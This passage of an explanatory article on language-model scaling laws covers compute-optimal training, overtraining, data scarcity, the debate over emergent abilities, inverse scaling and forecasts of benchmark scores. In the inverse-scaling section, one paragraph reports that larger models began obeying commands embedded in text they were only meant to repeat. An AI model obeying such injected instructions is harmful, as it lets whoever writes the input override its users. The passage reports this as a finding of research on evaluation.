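The second method also has a flaw, though a smaller one. The valleys are not exact parabolas, and unless α and β are equal, the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly off. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this happens even with noise-free data. They also applied the method to the runs that Meta had used to plan Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method recommended about 60% more text than a direct fit of the formula, and they estimated that this would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Most of the estimated waste disappeared when they removed runs that were badly placed around the valley's lowest point.

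A more basic difficulty is that several sets of constants can fit the same runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted DeepMind's formula to four published series of training runs by the usual procedure. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared what each fit implied for budgets up to 300 times larger than any in the data. The fits' forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Some of this spread came from the usual procedure stopping short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75. To address this, they propose a search that rules out whole regions of constants at a time and reports the range of forecasts from all the good fits.

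Other researchers doubt the formula itself. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it often fits worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D, and they recommend dropping it. *Skaling* (2026) combines it with the link between model size and data in OpenAI's 2020 formula. On one published collection of runs, the combined formula hardly improved the most distant forecasts, but when fitted to only an L-shaped subset, it reduced the error from 9.8 to 1.6. Outsiders often can't check such choices. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 provided their analysis code.

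This uncertainty affects the best split as well as the loss. For runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues could say only that the best ratio probably lies between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. I would treat 20 tokens per parameter as a good rule for the sizes people have tested, and as a guess beyond them.

### Why developers train past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company also pays for compute each time somebody uses the model, about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. A smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss and be cheaper to run.

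The corrected formula shows the terms of the exchange. Each row below has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, about 1.97.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Cost per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 100% |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 50% |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 25% |

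Halving the model's size adds 30% to the training compute. The saving in compute to run it makes up for this once users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model, which a popular service can do fairly quickly. Halving the size again quadruples the training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire loss above the floor. The figures are extrapolations, but the pattern explains why developers train on much more text than the optimum without shrinking their models indefinitely.

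Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, is an extreme case of overtraining. Its 8 billion parameters were trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, according to the blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question*. Training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla used, for a model one ninth of the size. Llama 3 405B had only about 39 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues write that developers generally overtrain their small and medium models on purpose, while the largest in a family often stay near the optimum.

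Loss remains predictable when models are trained well past the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used experiments with 300 times less compute to forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times that ratio.

Overtraining has made small models much easier to use but much harder to produce. Someone with a single good graphics card can run an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, but a university would need more compute to train such a model itself than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

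### Repeated text and the remaining supply

DeepMind's law made text a scarce resource. Scaling up from a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens to one with a trillion parameters requires about 260 billion tokens under the 2020 law, but about 20 trillion under DeepMind's. Chinchilla's own training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times.

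Repetition works surprisingly well up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured its value in 2023, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. If a collection has U different tokens and the model reads it again R times after the first pass, it is worth about

U + 15.4·U·(1 − e^(−R/15.4))

tokens of fresh text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the collection, so almost nothing is lost. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. The online notes *Scaling Laws* describe the decline as predictable, which means that a developer can plan for it. Where text is short, the extra compute buys less and less.

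Repeating training text can also distort the measurements. DeepSeek found that the best model size grew as C^0.58 on OpenWebText2, faster than on its main dataset, and attributed this to the text's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek repeated the text, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

How much text remains is uncertain. The most cited estimate is still Epoch AI's from 2024, which put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for quality and some repetition. Epoch AI expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they overtrained heavily. The first year of that window is nearly over. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) trained on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the central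 estimate, but the developers of the strongest models don't disclose how much data they use.

The date when text runs out depends heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters that developers choose. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 700 times Llama 3 405B's. At 200 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at a tenth of that compute. Progress would not stop at once, because developers could still enlarge the model, repeat text, generate new text with other models, or select better text, which can lower the compute needed for a given result. None of the early scaling laws measured how much these methods can make up for a lack of new text.

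### An accurate trend with costly advice

OpenAI's law for the loss passed a demanding test when GPT-3 landed close to the predicted line, but the guidance on model size drawn from it was wrong. The line described models trained with OpenAI's recipe, including GPT-3. Such a trend can show how well a recipe will do with more compute, but not how well an untried recipe would do.

The mistake was also nearly invisible at small scale. The table compares the two rules from the same starting point, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, using losses calculated with the corrected formula.

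| Training compute (FLOP) | Split under the 2020 law | Loss | Split under DeepMind's law | Loss | Compute wasted by the 2020 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.530 | the same | 2.530 | none |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 29 billion, 69 billion | 2.154 | 10 billion, 200 billion | 2.131 | about a third |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 830 billion, 240 billion | 1.995 | 100 billion, 2 trillion | 1.955 | about three quarters |

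After a hundredfold increase in compute, the losses differ by 0.023, about as much as two of OpenAI's runs that differed only in their random initialization. Even so, a better split would have reached the same loss with a third less compute, and with three quarters less after another hundredfold increase. The model in the last row of the 2020 column is plausible, since Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

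The missing floor also affects long-range forecasts. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a 2022 LessWrong post, showed this by plotting the two laws together. OpenAI's curve falls below DeepMind's floor of 1.69 at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more compute than Chinchilla used. The crossing point is approximate because the two companies trained on different text, but beyond it the older law predicts a loss that is impossible under the newer one at any scale.

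An experiment using less than half a percent of Gopher's training compute could have shown, before anyone built Gopher, that OpenAI's scaling law recommended models that were too large. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models on 10²¹ FLOP each, one with the 4.7 billion parameters that the law recommended and one with 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

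## The dispute over abilities that appear suddenly

The scaling laws of OpenAI and DeepMind predict a model's average loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. GPT-3's loss, for example, was close to the fitted line, but its ability to do arithmetic rose suddenly.

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this combination was typical of large language models. They compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any one task is such a small part of it that a model can learn the task abruptly while the average hardly changes.

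Their examples came from three families of models. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with up to 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on the exam questions of MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, but the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved little as they grew about a hundredfold, but then the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

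Predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment for a developer, because lower loss usually brings better results on average. But the developer may not know in advance what the model will be able to do, and some of its new abilities could be harmful. Testing the finished model helps only partly, because an ability can go unnoticed until somebody types the right prompt. Ganguli and colleagues mention a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

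### Emergent abilities

Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many more such cases and called the abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones do not. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the scores stay near chance until compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from the smaller models.

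The cases came mainly from five families of models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tests came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by researchers. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

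Another case was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had only matched chance on it. Its developers reasonably suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, also did no better than chance when given one example in the prompt. But PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, scored above chance after Google trained it with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developers' explanation turned out to be unnecessary.

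Wei and colleagues also counted methods as emergent if they helped only large models. For example, prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not treat the scale at which an ability appears as fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both were much larger and had used more training compute. Better training data may have been the reason. A threshold such as 10²³ FLOP therefore describes one family of models, and later developers may reach the same ability with much less compute.

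### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models often improve smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If an answer has k tokens, the scorer demands that all of them be right, and the errors are independent, then

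accuracy ≈ p^k.

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 2 to 0.5.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Five-token answers fully right | Ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 | 1% | 0.01% |
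| 0.60 | 4 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 95% | 90% |

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the top row would get about one ten-token answer in 10,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 1,000 questions and seem to lack the ability entirely. Multiple-choice tests can cause a similar distortion, because a model gets no credit for a question until the right option becomes the most probable one, and then it gets full credit.

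Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered through its API, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were four or five digits long. When they rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved gradually instead. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. Four models are a small sample for judging how smooth a curve is, but all three results matched the researchers' predictions.

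"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied on published results because PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private and couldn't be queried. BIG-Bench's tasks use 39 preferred metrics, and at most five of these showed any sign of emergent abilities. In Wei's hand-marked list of cases, over 92% used one of two metrics, multiple-choice grading or an exact match with the right answer. That percentage would mean more if it accounted for how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. A more direct check was possible for LaMDA because its outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, its Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, improved smoothly.

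Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

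The paper also warns that some jumps may appear by chance. BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, combined with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, give nearly 90,000 combinations, and anyone who searches that many curves will find some that jump.

### Objections to the metric explanation

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and it leaves open that models may have such abilities. The evidence supports this weaker claim well.

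Even where the explanation is right, the jump may still matter. Someone who asks for a sum or a working program usually needs all of it to be right, so an answer with two wrong digits is little more useful than one with four. For that person, a model that goes from 11% to 60% has gained an ability, even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want.

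Finding a smooth metric after the fact is also not enough to predict how a future model will score. To predict the accuracy of a model that does not exist yet, a developer must first predict its accuracy per token, and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies any error in that prediction. If the predicted accuracy per token is 0.95 but the true value could be between 0.93 and 0.97, the share of correct ten-token answers could be between 48% and 74%. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks was improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that this did not enable them to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

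Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. The clearest early evidence came from a study by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, which plotted test scores against loss instead of model size.

### Thresholds of loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 tasks at regular intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

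On eight tasks, the scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam test, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three larger models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The same threshold appeared on the two exam tests when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

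The Brier score, however, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task. Suppose a model does no better than chance on a set of four-option questions. If it always picks option A with full confidence, its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 1.5. If it gives every option a probability of one quarter, the score is 0.75. This improvement comes entirely from lower confidence. The same effect may account for part of LaMDA's smooth improvement, which would make that result weaker evidence than the rescored arithmetic.

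If an ability depends on loss, a developer can use a scaling law to estimate when a planned model will cross the threshold. But someone first has to find the threshold by training a model that crosses it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and vocabulary.

### Differences between training runs

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples, usually have almost the same overall loss but may have different abilities.

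Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers from hundreds of random seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing almost completely. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a jump. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token in each answer.

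Training hundreds of large models would be far too expensive, so the researchers ran a more realistic test using Qwen2.5, an open-weight family. They randomised its last layers 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group could not answer in the required format, while the other did at least as well as guessing. Nearly all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters were in the better group. The copies are only a rough substitute for separate training runs, because they shared most of what they had learned in pretraining.

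Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a network. They used the Pythia models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes and saved copies from throughout training. In one task the model read the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some of the small models never learned this. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

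In the run the researchers show in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, some attention heads began attending to the previous token, and others began copying from the earlier sequence. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy immediately gained most of the ability. This experiment supports a causal explanation, which a graph of scores can't do, but the models were small and each task consisted of a single example.

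These findings fit the theory that models learn many separate skills. If each skill arrives abruptly but at a different time, the average loss can still fall smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

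### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models can also get worse at a task as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest with a prize fund of $250,000, invited people to find such tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 entries. The organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Some of the models were private, so entrants could not have tuned their tasks to them. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000. None won a larger prize, mainly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in practice.

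The winning tasks are easy for people. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten correctly answered examples in which the good bets all happened to win and the bad ones to lose. In the final question, David took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a bad decision. Small models answered at about chance level, while larger ones followed the pattern in the examples and labeled the winning bet a good decision.

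The table gives five of the tasks, with the results of two larger models that the organisers received after the contest.

| Task | Suspected reason for inverse scaling | PaLM (540 billion parameters) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap: end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | memorised text overrides the instruction | slight recovery, still below the smallest PaLM | below every GPT-3 model |
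| Redefine: treat π as 462 and give its first digit | memorised meaning overrides the new one | still getting worse | not tested |
| Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so does he have no pet? | imitation of a common human error | partial recovery, still below the smallest PaLM | almost perfect |
| NeQA: choose what a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon | the model answers the easier question without "not" | slight recovery, still below the smallest PaLM | not tested |
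| Hindsight Neglect | the examples also fit a wrong rule | strong recovery | 100% |

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then rose again as models grew, and on the other task, PaLM improved throughout. A single worked example in the prompt made the remaining four U-shaped or flat.

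The Google team suspects that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and get the wrong answer, while large models can ignore it. This explanation fits Hindsight Neglect and NeQA well, but the team did not test it. Zhao and colleagues found another possible cause in a counting task. Average accuracy dipped at some model sizes only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept getting better.

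Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP as they learned to follow the examples, then got worse because they began to obey the commands. The organisers measured this task by loss, so a pass-or-fail threshold can't explain the reversal. A developer who extended the early trend would have wrongly predicted further improvement and missed a security weakness.

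Researchers still find inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 standard benchmark problems on which larger models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families do worse than smaller ones. These make up 4% to 11% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning after training, presenting tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason longer.

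### Can anyone see a jump coming?

*Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) describes specific abilities as still hard to forecast, unlike loss. One difficulty is that scores on different tasks follow different curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast scores on 66 tasks without assuming the shape of the curve. Its forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves. But it makes them using data from the first fifth of a training run, by which time the developer has already decided to build the model.

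Benchmark scores are also imperfect measures of ability, since they reflect mislabelled questions and test material that leaked into the training text. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used many benchmarks to estimate a few underlying abilities, allowing for both model size and measurement error. These estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method that ignored measurement error. This should help with noisy scores, but it doesn't predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

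The most direct attempt to forecast a jump uses changes inside the network as a warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their seeds and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token, so Howe used the time at which that head formed as the signal. Models whose heads formed earlier also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The signal typically appeared 975 training steps before the model learned induction, or about 15% of the run.

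Howe recorded the predictions before collecting the data, so he could not choose a convenient measure afterwards. He also tried to make the method fail by training models on an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself. The simple signal then gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the models could not learn induction. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, and nobody has identified these for most of the abilities that developers and regulators want to be warned about.

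## GPT-4 and forecasting scores from small training runs

While researchers argued over whether jumps in ability were real, OpenAI was trying to forecast a large model's results before training it. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts its researchers made before training finished, one of the model's final loss and the other of its results on part of a programming test.

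OpenAI wanted forecasts because a developer can try many settings on a small model but can't afford to repeat a run the size of GPT-4's. The developer therefore needs to know that settings chosen at small scale will still work at large scale. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run, which helped it find and fix some bugs.

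### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none of them with more than 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where c is the floor and b is negative. The researchers made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. They report that it matched the final loss "with high accuracy", but they show this in a graph and give no figure for the error.

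OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, so the model could not have memorised it. The fitted curve included a floor, a level below which the loss cannot fall however much compute is used. The floor makes a large difference when extrapolating from small runs to GPT-4, so the forecast's success is also some evidence for including one, which OpenAI's 2020 fits for language models had not done.

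### The forecast for HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k),

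using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Suppose the left side is 2 for the largest of these models, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%, and k is 0.2. A thousand times the compute multiplies the left side by 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. That brings it down to 0.5, for a typical pass rate of 60%.

The logarithm makes early progress visible. An improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, although the first would hardly change an ordinary score. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI therefore had to leave out the hardest problems.

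OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended and published them with the results. Its graph for the third-easiest group of problems shows a very accurate forecast. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The company published no forecast for the whole test, on which GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%.

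### Results that OpenAI did not forecast

GPT-4 also took a long list of exams designed for people, and its gains over GPT-3.5 were very uneven.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| AP Calculus BC, graded 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, graded 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
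| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. Some of these exams have few questions, so a small change such as the one on the AMC 10 may be due to chance. Even so, nobody could have predicted from an accurate loss forecast that the model would improve so much in calculus and not at all in literature.

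OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect, the task about judging lucky and unlucky bets, as an example of an ability that is hard to predict. GPT-4 reversed the downward trend in the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, so extrapolating from those scores would have wrongly predicted an even lower one for GPT-4.

Outsiders could not check any of the forecasts. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and it measured the loss on a private set of code. It also did not say how many other forecasts its researchers had tried. OpenAI promised to register forecasts for more abilities before future large runs and hoped that other developers would do the same.

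### From compute to loss to score

Meta published much more about how it planned Llama 3 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage forecast, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy. Carrying it out took four steps:

1. Train models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and find the best model size for each budget.
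2. For these best models, measure the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, and fit a straight line to it against the logarithm of compute.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy, using the same small models and the older Llama 2 family.
4. Extend the line to the planned compute, and read the accuracy off the curve.

The loss on the correct answer is useful because it can improve steadily while accuracy is still at chance. Meta also used such forecasts to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used the results to predict how a large model trained on that mixture would perform.

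Meta had to extend the line from compute to loss to 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model. The S-curve needed less extrapolation, because the largest Llama 2 model had used about 1/50 of the new model's compute. The finished model scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Meta reports that its forecast was only slightly too low. This was a fairly easy target, however. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3%, and Meta was building a model to compete with it, so guessing a similar score would have come close.

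Errors in the two stages can add up, because an error in the loss forecast carries over into the predicted score, along with any error in the curve.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't fully capture. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting scores on these tests to those probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, it gets the question right. If it puts 0.5 on one of them, it gets the question wrong, although its loss on the correct answer is the same. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

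### From compute directly to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss. Working at Apple, they carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve common benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter held fixed, they fitted

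−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, for example, 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 20%, the formula predicts 36%, 53% and 67% after three successive tenfold increases in compute. It predicts 8% with a tenth of the original compute and 2% with a hundredth. A plot of such scores could easily look like a sudden jump.

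The team fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested them on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the team compared methods, two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, while direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points with this formula and 2.0 with a more flexible one. For ARC Challenge, a two-stage curve fitted the small runs better than one of the direct curves but gave a worse forecast, so how well a method fits small runs is a poor guide to how well it forecasts larger ones.

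This is good evidence for direct fits at short range, but the Apple team didn't test whether they would beat Meta's method over a factor of several thousand. The team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too erratic. They could not make useful forecasts for a benchmark until the models had passed a certain amount of compute. The choice of training text also mattered, since models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

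### Comparing models that others have trained

All these methods require a series of training runs. Meta's largest planning run would have taken a hundred V100 chips about a month at 30% of their peak speed. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made forecasts without training any models. They used the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks.

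The scores rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combined ones. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, the first score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given level. The researchers then fitted an S-curve relating the combined scores to results on a new task.

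Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested them on the other 30. The tasks included four from the list of emergent abilities, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The curves predicted the stronger models' results accurately, and much better than curves based on training compute did. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. These forecasts held up well and, unlike OpenAI's, were public before the results were known.

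Their method also predicted, from the results of weaker models, how GPT-4 would do on two tests of AI agents, in which a model has to carry out a task over many steps. There are only one or two data points per test, though.

The main limitation is that the method needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which somebody planning a model would have to forecast first. Kearns also objects that the first combined score is mostly a stand-in for model size and doesn't measure an ability. But a stand-in can still be useful for forecasting, and the combined scores must contain information beyond size and compute, since they predicted better than either did.

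Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the score a developer could reach with a given pretraining budget and good further training. Using the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models should fall below. For 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the forecast is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

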